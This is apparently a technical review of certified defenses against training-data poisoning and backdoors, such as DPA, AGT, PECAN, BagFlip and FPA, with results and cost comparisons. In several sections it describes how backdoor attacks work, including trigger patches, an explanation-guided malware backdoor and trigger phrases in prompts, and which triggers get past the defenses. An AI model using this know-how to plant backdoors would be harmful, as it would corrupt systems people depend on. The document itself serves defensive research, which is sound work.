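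With this check and overlapping training sets, they certified half of the test predictions on a dataset of house prices in Ames, Iowa, against changes to 1% of the training data. The dataset has about 2,600 training examples, so the guarantee covers about 26 deletions. It protects against an attacker who has inserted up to 26 examples, but not against one who has replaced or removed any. Their nearest-neighbor method certified only 30% of the predictions against changes to 4% of the training data, or roughly 100 changes, but those changes can include insertions.

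## Do the certificates hold against backdoor triggers?

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input that the trained model later classifies. A certificate against backdoors therefore needs a second limit besides the poisoning budget, the set $V(x)$ of all inputs that the attacker could make by adding a trigger to a clean input $x$. For images, $V(x)$ could contain every image whose pixels each differ only slightly from those of $x$, or every image that differs from $x$ in at most 64 pixels.

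### Two different guarantees

A successful backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier produces predictions like these:

| Training data | Plain stop sign | Stop sign with a yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "stop" | "stop" |
| Poisoned | "stop" | "speed limit" |

DPA's theorem holds for any input, including one with a trigger. Let $g_D(z)$ be the label that an ensemble trained on $D$ gives to an input $z$. If a triggered input $x^*$ has a certified radius of $r$, then every training set $\tilde D$ within $r$ insertions and deletions of $D$ satisfies

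$$g_{\tilde D}(x^*)=g_D(x^*)$$

This rules out a difference between the two entries in the right-hand column of the table, but not a difference between the columns. If the yellow square also caused an ensemble trained on clean data to answer "speed limit", the two entries would agree, and the certificate would be valid.

AGT's backdoor certificate covers both changes at once by requiring the network to give the correct label for every $x^*$ in $V(x)$ and every $\theta$ in the parameter interval. To check this, Sosnin and colleagues run the same final forward pass as for ordinary poisoning, but start it from a range of values for each pixel. If the correct class is still certain to score highest, no combination of poison and trigger within the limits can cause an error. One check covers all of $V(x)$, so the developer doesn't have to see the triggered input first.

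Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, use a similar definition for ensembles. For every $\tilde D$ within the budget and every $x^*$ in $V(x)$, they require

$$g_{\tilde D}(x^*)=g_D(x)$$

The bottom right entry of the table must match the top left one. The definition also applies in reverse, which matters because a deployed system may receive an input that already contains a trigger. If removing the trigger counts as an allowed change, the developer can certify the input as it arrived, and the guarantee also covers the clean version.

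### Can partition methods stop a backdoor?

Sosnin and colleagues write that AGT "enables reasoning about backdoor attacks, where these partitioning approaches cannot." Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, point out that ensembles such as DPA remain vulnerable to changes in the test input, even to a single feature. But Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, state that these ensembles do protect against backdoors, assuming the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

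Both positions follow from the definitions. Wang and Feizi's assumption is that $g_D(x^*)=g_D(x)$. Together with DPA's guarantee, it gives

$$g_{\tilde D}(x^*)=g_D(x^*)=g_D(x)$$

which is what the definition in *PECAN* requires. Without the assumption, the second equality is missing. Counting votes on $x^*$ can't supply it, because DPA's proof doesn't cover how a model's vote changes when the input changes.

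How much this matters depends on the trigger. In one test, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.2% of the MNIST training images with nine small patches, each 4 by 4 pixels. The attack fooled an undefended network on 85% of triggered images, but DPA certified a wrong label for only 0.5%. A small patch has little effect on the predictions of a model that hasn't learned to associate it with a label.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that already pushes clean models toward the label the attacker wants. In the explanation-guided backdoor attack on malware detectors, for example, the attacker finds the features that matter most to the detector, sets them to chosen values in some harmless training programs, and later sets them to the same values in malware. Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on EMBER, a collection of 600,000 training programs, by poisoning 0.1% of them and changing three of 2,351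 features. DPA certified a wrong label for 34% of the triggered malware.

DPA's theorem still held. If the radius is computed for the triggered program, as it would be in deployment, an ensemble trained on clean data would have made the same mistakes on the same programs. That is enough for a developer who only wants to know what poisoning adds to an attacker's power, but not for someone who has to keep malware out.

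### What AGT's stronger guarantee costs

Sosnin and colleagues tested AGT's backdoor certificate on a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They first trained it without the rarest disease class, using a method that makes networks less sensitive to small image changes. Then they added scans from that class, some of them possibly poisoned, and retrained only the network's final dense layers. The attacker could shift every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, both in the poisoned scans and in the test image.

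With $\epsilon=0.009$, the certified accuracy was below 50% even without poisoning, and more poisoning lowered it further. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this $\epsilon$ is a shift of just over two gray levels in an 8-bit image.

Without poisoning, the parameter interval is a single point, so loose training bounds can't explain the first result. Sosnin and colleagues attribute it to the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. They also note that a tighter check of the finished network could certify more, so the true accuracy under attack may be higher.

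A yellow square instead changes a few pixels by a large amount. The definition of AGT's certificate allows for this, because $V(x)$ can be any set that the bounds can handle. If the square's position is known, the developer can let the pixels inside it take any value and keep the others fixed. If the position is unknown, the developer has to repeat the check for each possible position, and a 4-by-4 square has 625 of them in a 28-by-28 image.

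### PECAN: certifying each model at test time

PECAN supplies the equality that DPA lacks. It uses the same kind of ensemble. For each input, a separate method tries to prove, model by model, that no trigger in $V(x)$ can change the prediction. Models for which the proof fails abstain.

For the malware detector, Zhang and colleagues use CROWN-IBP, which combines the two kinds of bounds that AGT uses in its forward pass. These bounds only have to cover changes to the input, because the weights of each trained model are fixed numbers, with no uncertainty built up over hundreds of training steps.

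Let $N_1$ be the number of certified votes for the winner, $N_2$ the number for the runner-up and $N_3$ the number of abstentions. In the worst case, the trigger alone makes every abstaining model vote for the runner-up. The attacker then uses poison to move certified votes, one per affected shard. The certified radius is therefore

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-\mathbb{1}[\text{ties go to the runner-up}]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

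Suppose 170 of 250 models vote "stop", 50 vote "speed limit" and 30 vote for other signs, and that ties go to "stop". DPA's radius is 60. If the test-time check succeeds for 150, 40 and 20 of these models respectively, the other 40 abstain and the radius falls to $(150-40-40)/2=35$. But the certificate now covers up to 35 insertions or deletions combined with any trigger in $V(x)$. If 100 models abstained, "stop" would need more than 100 certified votes to outnumber the abstentions alone.

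In the malware test, the attack succeeded on 67% of triggered malware against an undefended network and on 2.2% against PECAN, counting only PECAN's predictions with a large enough radius. PECAN abstained on 68% of the triggered malware and on 56% of the programs in the clean test set. When Zhang and colleagues made it answer every time, with or without a certificate, the attack's success rate rose to 25%, compared with 29% for the best uncertified defense they tried.

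For images, PECAN used PatchGuard++, a defense against patches added at test time, instead of CROWN-IBP. On two classes of CIFAR-10 with an 8-by-8 patch, PECAN reduced attack success from 96% to 0.9%, compared with 6.2% for DPA, but it abstained on 77% of the triggered images. PECAN matched DPA on MNIST because the setting chosen for the test-time check made the two methods equivalent.

Larger networks make the test-time check slow. With a tighter verification method, certifying one TinyImageNet image took 42 minutes for 100 networks.

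### Adding noise to the data and the input

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, presented what they describe as the first certified defense against backdoors. It applies smoothing over training sets to trigger patterns, with random noise on the training images. If $\delta_i$ is the pattern that the attacker added to training image $i$, the certificate holds when

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}<R$$

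With high probability, a triggered input then gets the same label as it would if the training images contained no patterns. Like DPA's guarantee, this one compares two training sets on one triggered input. Read literally, the definition removes only the patterns from the comparison set and leaves any labels the attacker changed.

The limit $R$ applies to all the patterns together. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that on CIFAR-10, RAB certifies a total change of length 3 at most, or a squared length of 9. Turning one color pixel from black to white adds 3 to the squared length, so the certificate covers at most three such pixels across the whole training set. An attacker who pastes an 8-by-8 patch onto 20 training images changes 1,280 pixels.

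*BagFlip*, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, combines noise with bagging. It draws a random bag of training examples and changes each pixel, with a fixed probability, to a different random value. It adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The certificate meets the full definition, which requires the poisoned ensemble to give the triggered input the same label that the clean ensemble gives the clean input. It covers attacks that modify existing training examples, but not attacks that insert new ones.

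A simplified calculation shows how the two kinds of randomness work together. Suppose there are two classes, pixels are black or white, and the noise flips each pixel with probability 0.2. The trigger changes one pixel. For the same reason as with random label flips, no noisy test input is more than $0.8/0.2=4$ times as likely with the trigger as without it. If the losing class has probability 10% without the trigger, the trigger can raise it to at most 40%. In the earlier bagging example, 50 of 50,000 examples are replaced and each bag holds 100, so poison reaches 9.5% of the bags. Even if every model trained on those bags voted for the losing class, its probability would be at most 49.5%, so the prediction is certified.

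BagFlip's actual proof is tighter because it also uses the noise on the training examples. If the attacker can change only one pixel per image, this noise partly hides the difference between poisoned and clean images. But each further pixel in the trigger adds another factor of 4. For a 64-pixel patch, the combined factor is $4^{64}$, or about $10^{38}$, which is too large for the calculation to certify anything.

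Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB's published results for one-pixel triggers. On handwritten zeros and ones with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip's certified accuracy was 96.5% and RAB's was zero. On two classes of CIFAR-10, BagFlip classified 71.7% of ordinary test images correctly at the noisiest setting compared. Its certified accuracy was 41.0% against the trigger alone, and 29.2% if the attacker could also poison 20 of the 10,000 training images. Certifying against the trigger therefore reduced accuracy more than adding the 20 poisoned images did.

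BagFlip's certified radius was almost zero on the full CIFAR-10 and on EMBER, which can't tolerate as much noise. PECAN adds no noise to the training data and had higher certified accuracy on both, though its radii were also small.

### Dividing the features instead of the examples

Feature partition aggregation (FPA), by Hammoudeh and Lowd, trains each model on some of the features of every training example, whereas DPA trains each model on a subset of the examples with all their features. With 180 models, for instance, each could train on every 180th pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, which is only five or six pixels.

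An attacker who controls one feature can change it in every training example and in the test input, but only one model uses that feature. The certified radius is again about half the vote gap, now counted in features. A feature that the attacker changes in both training and testing counts once, because it affects the same model both times.

If an attacker controls one of the many sensors used in a temperature forecast, every training example is partly poisoned. This defeats DPA and bagging, but in FPA the attacker can change only one vote.

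FPA classified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certified radius of 13 pixels or more, and its accuracy was 62.4%. On MNIST, the median certified radius was 12 pixels and accuracy was 87.2%. With 180 models, FPA certified 41% of CIFAR-10 predictions against changes to 25 pixels. The attacker can alter those pixels in all 50,000 training images, for a total of up to 1.25 million changed pixels.

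The changes must stay within the same small set of features. A 5-by-5 square that always appears in the same corner uses 25 pixels of the budget. If the attacker pastes the square in a different place in each training image, the changes can cover all 1,024 pixels. The main guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't change labels or insert examples.

In the PECAN experiments, the malware attack always used the same three features, and FPA let through only 0.7% of the triggered malware, although it abstained on 65%. Against the 8-by-8 patches on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was zero, but only because FPA abstained on every image. Each of its 256 models used only four pixels of an image and could predict little better than chance.

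### Trigger phrases in text

Suppose the trigger is a three-word phrase that the attacker inserts into a 100-word prompt. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. Inserting the phrase makes the prompt longer and moves every word after it, which is more than a small change to the original numbers. Replacing a word is also a large change, because one word can't be changed gradually into another. A box of numbers wide enough to contain every possible word would also contain countless combinations that match no text, so bounds over it would probably be too loose to certify anything.

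If the developer knew the phrase, $V(x)$ would contain only the original prompt and 101 altered versions, one for each place the phrase could go. A program could check them one at a time. But the attacker chooses the phrase, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{14}$ possible three-word phrases.

Counting changed features doesn't automatically solve this. If each FPA model used certain positions in the prompt, inserting one word near the start would shift the later words and could affect almost every model. A classifier that only counts how often each word occurs avoids the problem, because inserting a three-word phrase changes at most three counts. However, each model would use only part of the vocabulary, and the classifier would ignore word order.

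A developer can compute a vote certificate for a particular prompt without listing possible triggers or knowing whether the prompt contains one. Suppose 251 models trained on separate shards vote on whether a prompt is harmful. (Certifying generated text takes more than a single vote.) For one prompt that contains a trigger phrase, 201 models vote "harmful" and 50 vote "harmless", so the certified radius is 75. If the attacker inserted at most 75 training texts, an ensemble trained without them would also label this exact prompt harmful.

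The label might still be different without the phrase, because a phrase such as "for a school exercise" could also influence models trained on clean data. The certificate doesn't rule that out. It also doesn't apply to other prompts with the same phrase. If the models split 130 to 121 on another prompt, its certified radius is 4.

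## How do the certificates compare on budget, accuracy and cost?

In their 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues compared AGT directly with voting and smoothing on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The attacker flips labels. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most, to reduce each image from 784 pixel values to 32 values. They then trained a classifier on these values and used AGT to bound its accuracy for different numbers of flips. They plotted these bounds alongside published results for a voting ensemble of 3,000 models and for the label smoothing of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

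AGT did better than smoothing only when the attacker could flip few labels. Sosnin and colleagues write that "there is no setting in which AGT outperforms DPA," the ensemble method. Smoothing is also a weak baseline on MNIST. Levine and Feizi note that the smoothed classifier got fewer than 60% of test images right even without an attack, and that most images had no certificate for a correct label at 200 flips.

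Sosnin and colleagues ran only AGT and copied the other two curves from earlier papers, so the methods did not start from the same features. The curve they label DPA comes from a plot of SS-DPA, the version for label flips. Its models used features that a deep network had learned from the unlabeled images, which are probably a better starting point than a linear projection to 32 numbers. With 3,000 shards, SS-DPA classified 93.9% of test images correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 50% at 645 label flips.

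Plain DPA would probably have done better too, except perhaps at the smallest budgets. With 3,000 shards, it certified half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions. Its hash ignores labels, so the same certificates also cover 509 label flips.

In this experiment, AGT's certificate assumes that the images have not been tampered with, as SS-DPA's does. An attacker who could alter or insert images would also change the 32 directions, which the proof treats as fixed. The comparison therefore applies only to label flips. It also tests AGT on a task with many classes, where its bounds are especially loose.

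### DPA's results by number of shards

Levine and Feizi summarize each ensemble by its median certified radius, the budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. Misclassified images count as uncertified, so an ensemble that is wrong on more than half of the images has no median radius.

| Dataset | Shards | DPA accuracy without an attack | DPA median radius (insertions or deletions) | SS-DPA accuracy without an attack | SS-DPA median radius (label flips) |
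|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |
| GTSRB | 200 | – | – | 96.3% | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | – | – | 95.8% | 176 |

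On MNIST, increasing the number of DPA shards from 1,200 to 3,000 raises the median radius by 61 and lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. With 3,000 shards, each model is trained on about 20 images, or two per digit. The average model classifies only half of the test images correctly, but the ensemble classifies 93% correctly.

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the larger ensembles in the table have lower accuracy and a lower median radius. With 100 shards, each GTSRB model trains on about nine pictures of each kind of traffic sign, and the models' votes are split among different classes. The only reason to use more shards is to certify some predictions against larger attacks, because an ensemble of 50 can't certify any prediction against more than 25 changes.

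The budgets are small relative to the data. The best median radius for DPA is 0.85% of the training set on MNIST, 0.05% on GTSRB and 0.02% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ensemble with that radius is 70% accurate, while ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 images are well over 90% accurate.

SS-DPA, which relies on trusted images, loses much less accuracy as the number of shards grows. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 shards lowered its accuracy by two points and raised the median radius from 25 to 392 label flips. With 50 shards, the median is at its maximum of half the number of shards, so the models must have been almost unanimous on at least half of the images.

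These figures date from 2020 and 2021. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election later raised certified accuracy by up to about five percentage points at particular budgets. For label flips, when the shards are large, the exact method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues (2026) can certify far more than a vote count.

### AGT's results on three other tasks

Sosnin and colleagues also tested AGT on household power use, retinal scans and steering angles. They did not run DPA on these tasks, and two of them are regression problems, where a plain majority vote doesn't apply.

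The network for predicting power use had about 650 parameters and was trained from scratch. AGT gave upper and lower bounds on its mean squared error under attack. These bounds loosened when the attacker could alter more records or change each one by more, and when the network was wider or deeper. Larger batches tightened them. With a higher learning rate, the network learned faster, but the bounds also loosened faster.

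In the retinal experiment, Sosnin and colleagues retrained a network with possibly poisoned scans of drusen, the rarest disease class. The natural baseline for the certified accuracy after retraining is the network's accuracy before it. If the certified accuracy is lower, the developer could guarantee better performance by not retraining.

When the attacker could only shift each pixel by up to 0.02, AGT's guarantee fell below that standard at about 500 poisoned scans per batch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.02 is about five gray levels in an 8-bit image. When the attacker could only change labels, the guarantee reached the original accuracy at about 600 wrong labels per batch. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could replace scans with anything, and the clipping threshold $\kappa$ then set a tradeoff between certified accuracy and accuracy without an attack.

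A budget of 600 scans in a batch of 6,000 is 10%, far more than DPA tolerates on any of its datasets. However, a developer who doesn't know how the bad labels are spread over the batches can claim a budget of only 600 in total, or about 0.6% of the 97,477 images. The task also has just two classes, and the layers that extract features from the scans never train on suspect data. It is also unclear what share of the new class 600 scans represents. According to the main text, each batch has 3,000 drusen scans, which makes the share 20%, but according to an appendix, new data is only 30% of the batch, which would make it a third.

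The steering network has several convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the camera image, followed by dense layers with 100, 50 and 10 neurons. Retraining the dense layers improved the predictions on the video with difficult lighting. In one illustration, Sosnin and colleagues showed the range of angles the network could predict if an attacker shifted 300 recorded angles per batch of 10,000 by up to 0.01 each.

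### How many training steps did AGT have to bound?

The number of gradient steps follows from the size of each dataset, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. The last three columns compare the time per step with and without AGT.

| Task | Training examples | Passes | Batch size | Gradient steps | Seconds per step with AGT | Seconds per step without AGT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
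| Power use | 2,049,280 | 1 | 10,000 | 205 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3 | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 2 | 6,000 | About 33 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles | 31,573 | 2 | 10,000 | 6 to 8 | 53 | 42 | 1.3 |

The step count for retinal scans assumes that each pass covers all the images. If a pass covers only the new class, there were fewer steps. The step count for steering angles depends on whether the program uses the last, incomplete batch of each pass.

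These training runs are very short. By comparison, 20 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, take about 100,000 steps with batches of 256. The number of steps matters because AGT's interval can only grow. If each step widened the interval by 1%, it would be about eight times as wide after 205 steps, and after 100,000 steps the factor would have more than 400 digits. Real growth rates vary with the network and the learning rate, but a method that works for 200 steps may be useless for 100,000.

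The two image networks needed so few steps because they had already done most of their learning on trusted data. On MNIST, three steps were enough for a classifier with 32 inputs. The longest run, on power use, trained one of the smallest networks. So the experiments support AGT for small models and for retraining the last layers of larger ones, but they don't include a deep network trained from scratch.

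### Training time and memory

Sosnin and colleagues repeat in their 2025 paper that AGT with intervals typically increases training time by less than a factor of two. The 2024 measurements support this for two of the four tasks. The ratio for the power-use task is slightly above two, and the retinal network took almost ten times as long per step. The MNIST ratio may also be misleadingly low, because both times include the projection to 32 numbers.

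The retinal task is probably slower because the attacker can change pixels as well as labels, so AGT has to carry bounds through every layer. In the steering task the attacker can change only the labels, so the images can pass through the fixed convolutional layers as ordinary numbers.

The overhead could be larger for bigger networks. Plain interval propagation takes at most about four times as much computation as ordinary training, but AGT also uses CROWN for the forward pass. For $m$ layers of $w$ neurons and a batch of $b$ examples, computation grows in proportion to $bmw^2$ in ordinary training and $bm^2w^3$ in CROWN. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the computation by about four in ordinary training and about eight in CROWN.

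AGT also needs extra memory. Ordinary training only needs the sum of the gradients in a batch, but SEMax and SEMin compare the examples with each other, separately for each parameter. Against a bounded attacker, AGT computes four limits per example and parameter. For the power-use network and a batch of 10,000, that is about 26 million numbers, or roughly 100 megabytes. A network with ten million parameters would need 1.6 terabytes for the same batch size. A program could keep only running totals and the $n$ most extreme values for each parameter, but with $n=100$ the larger network would still need about 8 gigabytes.

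DPA trains $k$ models, but each uses only $1/k$ of the data, so with the usual number of passes they process as many examples in total as a single model trained on all the data. Starting each training run adds some time, however. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, Levine and Feizi needed about 0.27 minutes per model, almost regardless of how few images a shard contained. The total was 13.5 hours on one GPU, though the models can train in parallel. The 50 models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total.

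AGT's three steps on MNIST took about five seconds on newer hardware, but its parameter interval is valid only for the budget the developer chose in advance. To find a prediction's certified radius, the developer has to repeat the calculation with different budgets, while DPA's vote count gives the radius directly.

### Storage, predictions and data

DPA's main burden after training is that it must run every model for each prediction. Sosnin and colleagues say that an ensemble of 3,000 models also takes 3,000 times the space of one, but this assumes that each model is as large as the single network it replaces.

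Wang and Feizi propose making the models smaller, since each has less data to learn from. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width. If a developer divides the width by $\sqrt{k}$, each model needs about $1/k$ of the computation, and all $k$ together need about as much as the original. The number of parameters in most layers falls by about the same factor. With 16 models, each layer would be a quarter as wide as in the original.

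The following table gives compute as a multiple of what one ordinary network needs. The training and prediction figures for the narrower models are those Wang and Feizi measured on ImageNet with 3 to 16 models.

| Cost | AGT | DPA, full-size models | DPA, narrower models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.3 to 9.6 for each budget | About 1, plus startup time for each model | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Storage | 3 (the network and two limits per parameter) | $k$ | Somewhat above 1 |
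| One prediction | 1 | $k$ | 2 to 6 |
| Certifying that prediction | Up to about 4 more with intervals, and more with CROWN | Almost nothing beyond the votes | Almost nothing beyond the votes |
| Training data | Enough for one good model | Enough for $k$ good models | Enough for $k$ good models |

With AGT, a developer can skip the bounds when a prediction doesn't need a certificate, and can discard the two limits per parameter once they are no longer useful. DPA has to run its whole ensemble for every prediction, whether or not it needs a certificate. All the timings are from before 2025, so current hardware would be faster, but the ratios should change less than the absolute times.

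Smaller models don't reduce the amount of data DPA needs. Sosnin and colleagues argue that partitioning can require thousands of times more data than training one classifier does. This is because each of the thousands of ensemble members needs enough data to be accurate. MNIST is an exception because 3,000 poor models can still form a good ensemble.

### DPA on ImageNet

In June 2023, Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a harder task, ImageNet with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They compared ensembles of 3 to 16 narrower networks with a single network trained on all 1,281,167 images. The table gives times on one GPU, and the prediction times are for the 50,000 validation images.

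| Models | Accuracy | Correct class among 100 guesses | Upper limit on the certified radius | Total training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
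| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Training an ensemble took less time than training the single network, but the ensembles were much less accurate. Even with three models, accuracy was almost 17 points lower, and a certificate could cover at most one inserted or deleted image. With 16 models, the ensemble classified fewer than one in five images correctly, and a certificate could cover at most eight insertions or deletions, or 0.0006% of the training set.

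Reducing the size of the networks explains little of this loss. A network half as wide as the original, trained on all the data, reached 50.7%. Four networks of that width, each trained on a quarter of the data, together reached only 32.1%. Training all four took about as long as training the single narrow network (3.3 and 3.4 hours), as expected if both setups process every image the same number of times.

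Predictions sped up less than the square-root rule implies. The last layer of each network has an output for each of the 1,000 classes, so its computation shrinks only in proportion to the width. Wang and Feizi expect a better speedup with wider networks or fewer classes.

They find the results for 100 guesses more promising, where the ensembles lost only 4 to 14 points. They treat this as a stand-in for an easier task, since the model only has to narrow 1,000 classes down to 100. Few applications could use a list of 100 classes directly, but the result suggests that voting can work on large datasets when the distinctions are coarse.

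Wang and Feizi also suggest a way to choose the number of shards that takes little compute. The developer trains single models on small parts of the data, finds the smallest part that gives acceptable accuracy, and divides the size of the full dataset by the size of that part. This is the same ratio, $N/n$, as in the Lethal Dose Conjecture. If 100,000 of ImageNet's images were enough, the data would support about 12 shards.

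The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because voting improves on the individual models. A single model trained on a third of ImageNet reached 32.9% accuracy, while the ensemble of three reached 35.9%. With a sixteenth of the data per model, a single model reached 10.9% and the ensemble 18.3%. These gains are far too small to make up for training each model on less data. Training one such model took only about 12 minutes.

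### Attacks beyond the certified budget

A certificate guarantees safety up to a given budget, but a larger attack may still fail. Wang and Feizi tested this by planting a backdoor in their ImageNet models. They pasted a black square into the center of some training images and changed their labels to one target class, then measured how often the models chose that class for validation images with the same square.

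With a 16-by-16-pixel square as the trigger and 32 poisoned images, the attack succeeded on 70% of the images against the single network and 23% against the ensemble of 16. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded on 98% against the single network and 97% against the ensemble. A single-pixel trigger is harder to learn. Even with 3,843 poisoned images, about 480 times as many as any certificate from 16 models could cover, the attack succeeded on only 2% of the images against the ensemble, compared with 81% against the single network.

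Wang and Feizi attribute the ensemble's advantage to what they call poisoning overfitting. Splitting the data doesn't change the share of poisoned images in an average shard, but it reduces their number, and a model trained on only a few can memorize them without learning a rule that carries over to new images with the trigger. Each of the 16 models trained on about two of the 32 images with the large square, but about 24 of the 384, which was evidently enough to learn such a rule. An attacker can overcome this protection by choosing an easily learned trigger.

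Sosnin and colleagues also compared AGT's bounds with actual attacks. On the retinal task, they labeled random drusen scans "healthy". This lowered the network's accuracy significantly, but not below the limit AGT had certified. On the power-use task, they altered 2,000 of the 10,000 records in each batch, moving each feature by up to 0.02 in whichever direction would push chosen parameters furthest. The parameters stayed close to the path they took without an attack, while AGT's intervals covered a much larger region. A stronger attack might have moved them further, but much of the gap probably comes from the bounds, since interval arithmetic was loose even on the ten-parameter classifier.

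## Can bounds on the training trajectory be tightened or combined with voting?

In the ten-parameter test, more than 95% of the width of AGT's intervals came from the calculation rather than the attacker, so a better calculation could certify more without changing the model. An optimization solver can compute tighter bounds because it tracks relationships between quantities that interval arithmetic ignores. Alternatively, a developer can accept loose bounds and apply them to each member of a voting ensemble. If the bounds show that a model can withstand a few poisoned examples, the attacker needs more of them to change its vote than DPA assumes.

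### Training as an optimization problem

A mixed-integer program maximizes or minimizes a quantity subject to constraints that link its variables, some of which must be whole numbers. A solver splits the problem into cases, computes a bound on the best value each case could achieve, and discards the cases that can't beat the best solution found so far. Solving these programs is NP-hard in general, but solvers can often discard most cases early.

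We can describe a poisoning attack this way by giving each training example $i$ a variable $s_i$ that is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not, and requiring $\sum_i s_i\le n$. For label flips, further constraints keep the original label when $s_i=0$ and let it change when $s_i=1$.

A ReLU neuron needs a switch. If its input $u$ lies between $L$ and $U$, its output $z$ has to satisfy

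$$z\ge u,\quad z\ge 0,\quad z\le u-L(1-a),\quad z\le Ua,\quad a\in\{0,1\}$$

These constraints force $z=u$ when $a=1$ and $z=0$ when $a=0$. The limits $L$ and $U$ usually come from interval arithmetic. If these limits are loose, the program is still exact but takes longer to solve.

Multiplying weights by activations makes the program much harder to solve because both can vary during poisoned training, whereas the weights of a finished network are fixed. The squared error and the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-y\hat y)$ for labels of −1 and 1, fit the program's format exactly, while the cross-entropy loss requires an approximation.

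### Solving each step exactly

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) encodes one complete training step, from the forward pass to the parameter update. For each parameter, it solves two optimization programs to find the largest and smallest possible values after the step. It keeps only the resulting intervals and starts the next step from those.

This is enough to fix the earlier one-parameter example, where the intervals grew without limit. The update there was $\theta-0.5(\theta-\bar y)$, and a solver must use the same value for both copies of $\theta$. After the first step, $\theta$ is at most 0.625 and $\bar y$ is at most 1.25, so the solver computes a maximum of 0.9375 for the second step. This bound is exact, as are the bounds for later steps.

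Lorenz and colleagues argue that their bounds avoid the divergence they found in FullCert because the parameter intervals can now shrink. The argument relies on a convex loss, which neural networks generally lack, although the researchers saw no divergence in their experiments. The table shows certified accuracy when an attacker can slightly alter every training example.

| Data | Largest change per feature | AGT | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
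|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Moons | 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-Moons | 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-Moons | 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris flowers, two classes | 0.1 | – | 88% | 100% |
| Iris flowers, two classes | 0.3 | – | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.001 | – | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.01 | – | 38% | 51% |

On Two-Moons, the extra computation makes no real difference when the changes are tiny. It helps when they reach 0.01, because interval arithmetic then accumulates more error.

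A program can also describe errors that don't fit a simple limit per feature. In a health survey of 714 adults over 50, Lorenz and colleagues allowed for the possibility that some people had rated their mental health one level too high. They proved that 91.5% of the model's test predictions would stay the same whichever of these answers were too optimistic. The model was poor, with an accuracy of 56.3% on the answers as recorded.

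Computation rises steeply with the batch size and the size of the changes. For the first two training steps, the solver explored 4 branches with batches of 10 and changes of up to 0.01, but 174,552 with batches of 100 and changes of up to 0.1. The number of programs also grows with the size of the network. AGT's power-use network has about 650 parameters and trains for 205 steps, so MIBP-Cert would have to solve roughly 270,000 programs, each covering a batch of 10,000 records.

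### Linking several steps

Solving each step separately still loses information, because the intervals don't record which examples the attacker has already altered. Suppose the one-parameter model trains for two steps, each on a different batch of four examples, and the attacker may change one label in the whole dataset. Separate programs allow one changed label in each batch, so they only bound $\theta$ to within 0.1875 of its clean value of 0.75. A program that covers both steps allows only one change in total. The attacker does best by changing a label in the second batch, which moves $\theta$ by at most 0.125.

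Sosnin and colleagues (2025) encode several training steps, or the entire training run, in one program. To limit the program's size, they can divide the run into windows and carry only intervals from one window to the next. They tested this on the ten-parameter classifier with one flipped label, for which interval arithmetic took about two seconds and gave a total width of 339.7.

| Steps per program | Width, linear approximation | Time | Width, exact program | Time |
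|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 | 66 seconds | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 275.4 | 60 seconds | 79.0 | 15 hours |
| 5 | 243.7 | 86 seconds | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| 7 | 228.5 | 105 seconds | 65.1 | 19 hours |
| 14 (all) | 207.7 | 157 seconds | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Making each step exact, as MIBP-Cert does, removes about 40% of the width. Most of the remaining improvement comes from linking the steps.

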